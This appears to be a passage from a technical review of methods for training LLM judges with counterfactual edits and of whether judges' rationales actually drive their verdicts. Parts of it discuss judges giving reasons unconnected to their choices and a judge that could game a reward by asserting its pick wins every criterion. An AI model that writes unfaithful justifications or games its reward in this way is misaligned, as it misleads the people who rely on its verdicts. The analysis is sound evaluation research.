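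Crome's pairwise judge still outscored RRM when an open model, Gemma-3-27B, replaced Gemini in naming the attributes and writing the edits. It scored 85.2 on RewardBench and 67.9 on reWordBench.

### Quality edits with imitation as the objective

Crome trains judges with losses that compare two answers. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) uses quality edits with plain imitation instead. Its method, CPA, trains judges that check a single answer against one criterion, for example in a safety check that an AI agent must pass before each step. Ordinary training data for such a judge contain answers to many different requests, so a safe and an unsafe answer may also differ in topic, length and tone, and the labels don't show which difference matters.

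For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another answer to the same request that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two in both orders, and the researchers keep the pair only if DeepSeek-R1 picks the right answer both times. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Each accepted pair becomes two training examples, one per order, in which the judge has to pick the answer that meets the criterion.

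The researchers mix these comparisons with the original single-answer examples and train Qwen3-8B on the mixture with SFT, so the contrast comes from the data, not the training objective. Each target output is a rationale followed by a verdict. For single answers, the researchers use Qwen's own rationale if it reaches the right verdict and DeepSeek-R1's otherwise. After training, the judge receives only single answers.

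The researchers trained a separate judge for each of six criteria. The table gives macro-F1. The last column, calculated from the sizes of the training sets, is the share of answers for which DeepSeek produced an acceptable opposite.

| Criterion | Untrained | SFT on single answers | CPA | Accepted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as written by a person | 64.0 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 99% |
| Contains nothing criminal | 67.5 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 95% |
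| Contains nothing harmful or offensive | 76.4 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92% |
| Makes no unsupported claims | 88.7 | 94.9 | 99.6 | 94% |
| Fills in a tool's settings from the conversation | 71.6 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 88% |
| Is correct | 78.5 | 94.5 | 97.7 | 85% |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | |

CPA improved all six judges, by 2.5 points on average. It also beat the best general-purpose model in the comparison, Gemini 3.6 Flash, by 11.8 points, but SFT on single answers accounts for 9.3 of those points. The general-purpose models were not trained on these datasets' labels.

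Several things other than the contrast could explain the 2.5 points. The CPA judges had about twice as many training examples and, with the same number of passes through them, about twice as many updates. Zangooei and colleagues did not try adding the new answers as single examples with the opposite label, which would have shown whether the comparison itself matters. They also trained each judge only once, and the spread they report comes from repeated runs of the same judge.

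The gain on correctness is also in doubt because the training and test sets can share questions. Each question in that dataset has a right and a wrong answer, and the researchers split the data by answer rather than by question. A judge may therefore train on the wrong answer to a question and be tested on the right one. In that case, CPA will have added a newly written right answer to the training data, which may closely resemble the test answer.

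Zangooei and colleagues also compared CPA with a common alternative, which trains one judge on single answers and another on pairs, then averages their weights. Their theory treats each loss as a bowl. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the lowest points for single answers and for pairs, $H_1$ and $H_2$ the curvatures of the two bowls, and $w$ the share of single answers in the mixture. Training on both together ends at

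$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \big(wH_1 + (1-w)H_2\big)^{-1}\big(wH_1\theta_1 + (1-w)H_2\theta_2\big)$$

For one parameter with $\theta_1 = 0$, $\theta_2 = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, joint training ends at 0.1 if the single-answer loss is nine times as curved as the pairwise loss, and at 0.9 if the pairwise loss is nine times as curved. An equal average of the weights gives 0.5 in both cases. Joint training can therefore follow the pairs where the pairwise loss is sharply curved and ignore them where it is flat. If the pairs differ only in the criterion, their loss should curve sharply along directions that affect how the judge applies the criterion and stay flat along those that affect only style.

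In the experiments, averaging reached at most 86.6, below SFT on single answers alone. That fits the theory, but the researchers did not measure the curvatures. The judge trained only on pairs scored just 75.9 on single answers, because a judge can learn which of two answers is safer without learning how safe an answer must be to count as "safe".

Zangooei and colleagues did not test DPO or GRPO on the same pairs. They suggest that each pair could be used for DPO unchanged, with the answer that meets the criterion as the preferred text. But this would train a model to write such answers rather than judge them. To train a judge with DPO, a developer would first need a right and a wrong judgment of each pair. GRPO could use the labels directly.

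### Surface edits in FairJudge

In *FairJudge*, researchers at Zhejiang University trained Qwen3-VL-8B as a judge in three stages, using about 16,000 examples from the JudgeLM data. SFT teaches the judge to apply a written rubric. DPO is meant to remove biases, using inputs with surface edits such as changes in answer order, length or formatting. GRPO is meant to make single ratings agree with comparisons.

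According to the main text, the preferred judgment in each DPO pair is unaffected by the surface edit and the rejected one is biased. The appendix mentions only that a stronger teacher wrote the preferred judgment. Pairs built that way could contrast a well-informed judgment with a poorly informed one, and the judge could learn little about surface cues from them.

The GRPO reward is also an indirect way to make comparisons and single ratings agree. A comparison earns 2 points if it matches the reference scores, and a single rating earns 2 points minus its distance from the reference, with a minimum of 0. Neither is checked against the judge's own verdict in the other format, so the two formats come to agree only as far as both match the references.

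The table gives agreement with the reference verdicts when the researchers left out each stage. People labelled the PandaLM test, and the last test comes from the same process as the training data.

| Stages | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 73.8% | 66.4% |
| DPO and GRPO | 74.1% | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| SFT and GRPO | 75.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% |
| SFT and DPO | 74.5% | 76.8% | 68.9% |
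| All three | 76.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |

Using all three stages works best on every test. Leaving out DPO lowers the score by 1.1 points on PandaLM, 1.2 on JudgeLM and 3.4 on the third test. Some of these differences may be noise, because the paper reports a second set of results for the untrained model that differ from those above by 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points. On JudgeLM, that gap is larger than the drop from leaving out DPO. The ablation also doesn't show whether DPO was the right loss, since the researchers did not try SFT on the same edited inputs.

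Agreement with reference verdicts is a poor test of a training stage meant to remove bias. The paper states that training reduces some biases, but it doesn't measure this directly, for example by swapping the answers or lengthening one and counting how many verdicts change. The closest measure it reports is the agreement between single ratings and comparisons, which was 60.6% for the untrained model and 65.5% for FairJudge, but a judge that favoured long answers in both formats would also score well.

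### Edits that change more than one feature

All three methods assume that the editing model changes only what it should. Crome's example shows how hard this is. To make the global-warming answer less clear, Gemini deleted the explanations of how each cause warms the planet. This also made the answer shorter and less complete, but the edit still passed the check. Gemini had listed those explanations under both clarity and completeness, so the attributes were never mutually exclusive.

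The published example from CPA changes more than one feature. Someone asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer gives two sentences of advice, while the edited one refuses and offers other help. The refusal is about 50% longer and shares no sentence with the original. A judge trained on this pair could learn the criterion, or it could learn that safe answers begin with "I cannot". Zangooei and colleagues describe their pairs as alike in style and length, but DeepSeek-R1 checked only which answer met the criterion.

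Surface edits can fail in the opposite way, by changing quality. If a paraphrase loses a detail and the developer labels it a tie, the judge learns to ignore that detail. Srivastava and colleagues chose unrelated questions over paraphrases partly for this reason. They also cite an earlier finding that language models asked to change one attribute often change others, such as by making a text more formal or removing its HTML tags.

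An occasional side effect does little harm if it is as likely to favour the better answer as the worse one, but side effects that always favour the same one are a problem. If improving an answer usually lengthens it and damaging an answer usually shortens it, the longer answer will be labelled better in most of the edited pairs, and the judge will learn to prefer longer answers from data meant to prevent that. Crome's mathematical guarantee shows that the number of surface cues hardly affects how well a model can recover the deciding features. But it assumes that quality edits never change a surface cue, so it does not cover this case.

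A developer can look for consistent side effects before training. Length, lists and headings are easy to count, and a simple classifier given the answers without the request can reveal less obvious patterns. Xu and Gao used a word-counting classifier of this kind to find the traces of injected errors in agent logs. None of the three papers reports such a check.

### Who decides which features count

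Crome has an advantage over methods that target length or formatting by name because it needs no list of surface cues, but it relies on Gemini to list the deciding features. Counting format as a deciding feature is reasonable for the global-warming question because the user asked for a table. But if Gemini tends to overrate some quality, every judge trained this way will overrate it too. Some of Gemini's entries are doubtful. For example, it lists omitting essential details as a way to improve conciseness, so an edit could make an answer worse and still be labeled "better".

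In CPA, the criterion determines which features matter, so a surface cue can become the deciding feature. The rubric for judging whether a text reads as written by a person counts tidy structure, full coverage and a neat closing as signs of AI. For most other judges, these would be surface cues or even merits. Five language models voted on the labels for this criterion, although the source dataset records who actually wrote each text. The CPA judge has therefore learned to recognize what language models label as AI writing.

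Preference data cannot settle which features count. Suppose the log-odds that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ depend on their qualities $q$ and lengths $\ell$:

$$(q_i - q_j) + b\,(\ell_i - \ell_j)$$

Here $b$ is the judge's bias towards length. Adding $t\ell$ to the quality of every answer and subtracting $t$ from $b$ leaves the predictions unchanged. The same verdicts could therefore come from a biased judge comparing equally good answers or from an unbiased judge comparing answers that improve with length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that a correction based on a prior assumption is right only if the assumption is. An edited pair can separate these two cases because it changes length while holding quality fixed, but someone has to decide that the extra length did not change the quality.

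The same paper tested fifteen judges and found a strong bias towards longer answers in cheap models and none in the most capable ones. It is therefore worth testing a judge for a bias before training on surface edits to remove it, because if the judge does not have the bias, the edits can only add whatever mistakes they contain.

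## Whether the written reasons match the verdict

A judge can pick the right answer and give a reason that had nothing to do with the choice. This mismatch can't be detected from verdict labels, so training on them improves a judge's reasons less reliably than its accuracy. Researchers who rated rationales found that training by contrast improved them modestly, but they rarely tested whether the stated reasons had produced the verdicts.

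### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often LLM judges reach the right verdict but give a flawed critique. In one example, a judge compares two short accounts of the causes of the French Revolution and correctly prefers A, praising its structure and describing both accounts as factually correct. A human reviewer preferred A because B contained historical errors. The paper used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the judges' critiques with ones people had written for the same pairs. Right verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small judge trained by reinforcement learning. In mathematics problems, right answers almost never came with invalid solutions.

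The difference comes from the number of possible outputs. A guess at the answer to an open-ended mathematics problem is almost always wrong, but a guess about which of two responses is better is right half the time. If a judge finds the real reason for 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 80%, and a quarter of its right verdicts are guesses.

The measure is strict, since a judge that finds a real fault the human reviewer missed also counts as flawed. But on 49 critiques checked by hand, Gemini was right 92% of the time when it compared their main points with a human critique. Without a human critique to compare, Gemini was right 73% of the time and GPT-4o mini 27%. The scores one language model gives to another's reasons therefore need checking.

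*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two OpenAI models both reach the correct verdict. A user wants ads for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts gave four reasons for their verdict, including that answer A never names the game and breaks the limit. The stronger model, o3, found three of the four. The smaller o3-mini found none, and praised answer B for its emoji and for a heading that claims the ads are under 100 characters. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", though nothing in the example suggests an intent to deceive. The example also doesn't prove that the emoji decided the verdict, because o3-mini may have responded to the missing name without listing it.

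### How accuracy can rise while reasons lag

A judge that writes its rationale first can still read the two answers when it reaches the verdict. Training on verdict labels can therefore raise accuracy either by improving the rationale or by making the verdict depend less on it. For example, if the rationale favours the right answer 70% of the time and the verdict always follows it, accuracy is 70%. If training then teaches the judge to overrule half of its bad rationales, accuracy rises to 85% and the share of verdicts that match their rationales falls from 100% to 85%, even though the rationales themselves haven't improved.

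Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in Con-J. As its mathematics judge became more accurate during training, its rationales became more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. They saved the judge at each doubling from 2,000 to 64,000 pairs of judgments and had GPT-4o grade its rationales. GPT-4o scored correctness from 1 to 5. It scored consistency as 3 if the rationale favoured the same answer as the verdict, 2 if it had no clear preference and 1 if it favoured the other answer. Ye and colleagues suspect that training on the labels improved the verdicts more than the reasoning.

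Six graduate students also graded rationales for 100 test questions, with three students on each.

| Human grade | Untrained | Con-J |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.47 |
| Consistency (1 to 3) | 2.91 | 2.87 |

Correctness clearly improves, but the drop in consistency amounts to only four rationales in 100 falling by one grade. The main evidence for that drop is therefore GPT-4o's grades across the six checkpoints.

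The students agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 for correctness and 0.85 for consistency (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4o agreed less well with the students' majority, at 0.44 for correctness and 0.65 for consistency. Its agreement on correctness was 0.62 on questions where it picked the right answer and 0.13 on questions where it did not, so Ye and colleagues excluded the questions it got wrong from the checkpoint study. GPT-4o gave the higher grade in every disagreement about consistency that they examined, so its grades probably understate how often Con-J's reasons don't match its verdicts.

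In one question, soldiers building a 2,000-metre line average 350 metres a day for three days, and the user asks what daily average they need for the last two. Answer 1 gives 700 metres, and answer 2 gives the correct figure, 475. Con-J picks answer 2, but its rationale describes answer 1 as "straightforward and accurate" and answer 2 as having a slightly simplified expression and a correct result. It omits answer 1's subtraction error, and GPT-4o scored the rationale 2 for both correctness and consistency.

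When consistency was 1 or 2, Con-J's verdicts were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. Ye and colleagues read these low-consistency rationales as a sign that the judge is struggling and avoids taking a side. A developer could use the rationales to choose which verdicts a person should check. But 59.9% is better than chance, so these verdicts drew on something the rationales did not state.

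Ye and colleagues also tested whether Con-J's rationales help another judge. They gave the rationales to the untrained model, which was more accurate with those from later checkpoints. Rationales from the final checkpoint helped about as much as GPT-4o's. This shows that the rationales carry useful information, but part of that information may be which answer Con-J favoured, since a weak judge can accept "answer 1 contains an error" without checking.

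### Selecting better rationales for training

Ye and colleagues started with 12,000 pairs of judgments in the pilot experiment where better rationales raised Con-J's accuracy by about 3 points. They kept the 9,050 pairs where GPT-4o agreed with the preferred judgment's verdict. They put the pairs with top grades for both correctness and consistency in a high-quality group and the remaining 3,181 in another. They then cut the high-quality group to the same size and trained a judge on each group.

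| GPT-4o's grade | Untrained | Trained on lower-quality rationales | Trained on high-quality rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 4.145 | 4.15 | 4.25 |
| Consistency (1 to 3) | 2.90 | 2.87 | 2.85 |

Selection raised correctness slightly, though the high-quality group may also have contained easier questions. Selection did not improve consistency, even though every preferred judgment in that group had the highest consistency grade. This may be because DPO also penalizes rejected verdicts that follow from their rationales. However, the differences in consistency are small enough to be noise.

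### Factual critiques in SFR-Judge

Wang and colleagues evaluated SFR-Judge's rationales with MetaCritique, which uses GPT-4 to split each rationale into simple statements and check them. Precision is the share of these statements that are true. Recall measures how much of GPT-4's own critique the rationale covers.

| Source of the critique | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 93.1 | 70.5 | 77.6 |
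| SFR-Judge 12B | 89.2 | 68.9 | 74.0 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 83.0 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Auto-J 13B | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Self-taught evaluator 70B | 77.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |

The 70-billion-parameter judge makes few false statements, which matters if a developer uses its critiques to revise answers. But a true statement may be irrelevant to the verdict. Adding "Answer B has a heading" to a critique on the decimals question would raise its precision even if the heading didn't influence the verdict. Recall partly measures resemblance to GPT-4, and Auto-J, which imitated GPT-4's judgments, has the highest recall in the table. The comparison also leaves out an SFT-only version of SFR-Judge and the models that the judges started from, so it cannot show that DPO made the critiques more factual.

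### Imitated and contrasted rationales compared directly

*Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge* (Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) compares rationales from judges trained with SFT and with DPO. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on judgments with rationales, then had it write ten judgments of each input. They used judgments whose score matched the label as preferred examples and those off by at least two points as rejected ones. They ran two rounds of DPO, on 5,000 inputs and then 500.

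Three volunteers compared rationales without knowing which judge had written them. They preferred the DPO judge's rationales to the original SFT judge's in 55% of cases, and to those of an SFT judge trained further on its own best judgments in 69%, for an average of 62%. The volunteers saw only cases where both judges had given the same score, so they could not favor a rationale for its better verdict. The result therefore supports a gain in rationale quality, though a small one over the original SFT judge.

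The two judgments in each DPO pair differed in their scores, but nobody had selected them for good reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues also had the SFT judge grade its own judgments, including the rationales, and used those grades to form the pairs. The resulting judge scored 71% on RewardBench, compared with 75% for the judge trained on pairs based on the labels. The SFT judge had tended to favour judgments that gave high scores.

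They also ran both judges without rationales, which gives a rough test of whether the verdict needs them.

| Judge | RewardBench, with and without rationale | Correlation with human ratings, with and without rationale |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69%, 69% | 0.49, 0.48 |
| SFT, then DPO | 76%, 74% | 0.52, 0.48 |

The DPO judge does slightly worse without its rationales, while the SFT judge does almost as well. The paper's text states that the DPO judge without rationales does significantly worse than the SFT judge, but its table contradicts this. Ziabari and colleagues found the reverse on Netflix's data, where the SFT judge fell below the untrained model when made to skip the rationale and the DPO judge was hardly affected. Neither training loss reliably makes verdicts depend on the written reasons. Removing the rationale also changes the prompt and the output format, so even a large drop in performance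 would not prove that the reasons mattered.

DPO, unlike SFT, discourages reasons that appear mainly in wrong judgments. But if praise for length appears more often in right judgments because the better answers in the data are longer, DPO will tend to encourage it too.

Imitation can also teach a judge to justify a verdict it already has. *JPO* (2026) describes this problem in a model that predicts the outcomes of criminal cases. The model's teacher saw both the case and the correct outcome, and in early experiments it wrote explanations that worked backwards from the outcome. Requiring the teacher to reason forwards from the facts improved the student's sentence predictions and made those predictions respond more reliably to changes in the facts.

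### Supervising the reasons as well

Contrastive training can target the reasons directly if both judgments in a pair have the same verdict, because the preferred judgment then differs from the rejected one in its reasons rather than its verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) builds such pairs from a stronger and a weaker rationale for the same correct verdict, and ranks the rationales without human explanations.

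Reinforcement learning can reward reasons too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the usual reward for a right verdict by a score for the judge's list of reasons. If people gave two reasons and the judge's list matches them in first and third place, the score is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. If the matches are in second and third place, the score is 0.58. On the decimals question, the judgment "A is shorter and easier to read. Better answer: A" would earn 0, but it would earn the full reward if only the verdict counted. When training rewarded only verdicts, the judge's agreement with human reasons declined. The combined reward raised agreement from 25% to 37% and accuracy on JudgeBench by 7 points.

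To compare a critique with human reasons, *EnGRICH* (2026) classifies each human point as matched, missing or contradicted. If the human point is that B's multiplication is wrong, a critique that calls B "less detailed" misses it, and one that says B calculates correctly contradicts it.

Asking a judge for more detailed reasons doesn't ensure that it bases its verdict on them. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a judge can choose A, declare A the winner on every criterion, and earn the full reward whenever A is right. The paper therefore adds a reward for agreeing with a separate model that assesses each criterion without seeing the judge's final choice. This makes the claims harder to fake, but a judge could still learn to write accurate claims and base its verdict on something else.

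### Testing whether a reason produced the verdict

The most direct test is to edit the feature cited in the rationale and run the judge again. Suppose a judge prefers the short, plain answer "0.9 is larger" to the formatted answer in favour of 0.11, with the rationale that 0.90 is more than 0.11. One can then swap the two numbers in both answers, keeping the heading and the confident tone. The formatted answer is now right, so the verdict should change. If the judge still picks the plain answer, the arithmetic probably did not decide the verdict. As a control, one can restore the numbers and remove the heading, which should not change the verdict.

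*JPO* applied this kind of test to 500 edited cases and counted how often the cited law, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction. An unchanged verdict does not always prove a reason false, because an answer with two errors can still lose after one is corrected. Measuring the change in the verdict's probability would catch some of these cases. The edit must also change only the named feature, and language models often fail to make such edits.

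A judge that passes may still have reached its verdict before writing its rationale. Researchers can test whether the rationale affects the verdict by changing the rationale and keeping the answers the same. *RFEval* (2026) inserts false reasoning into a model's output and checks whether the conclusion changes to match. In the decimal example, one could insert "0.11 has more digits, so it is larger" and let the judge finish. A judge that still chooses 0.9 may be ignoring its rationale or may have detected the error, so *RFEval* also checks whether the model identifies the flaw. A switch to 0.11 would show that the rationale influences the verdict, but the verdict would be wrong.

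*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers. The observer sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one, with and without the explanation. If a judge's stated reason is what led to its verdict, that reason should help an observer predict the verdict on an edited version of the pair.

Changing irrelevant information can show whether a judge's written reasons depend on it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of summaries that one language model had written to say the same thing. They labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program. When the labels were swapped and the verdict did not change, up to about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations used language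 that fitted the labels, while three of the other models stayed at or below about 10%. Tapwal and colleagues consider resistance to such cues necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

Having the judge work through criteria before deciding did not stop it from favoring padded summaries. Padding one summary raised its share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points when the judge gave a direct verdict, and by 9 to 14 points when it worked through criteria. The increase was at most 2 points when the judge had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone. However, the scoring prompt still included the summaries, so the judge could have used them despite the instruction to rely only on its notes. Removing them from that prompt would force the judge to score from its notes.
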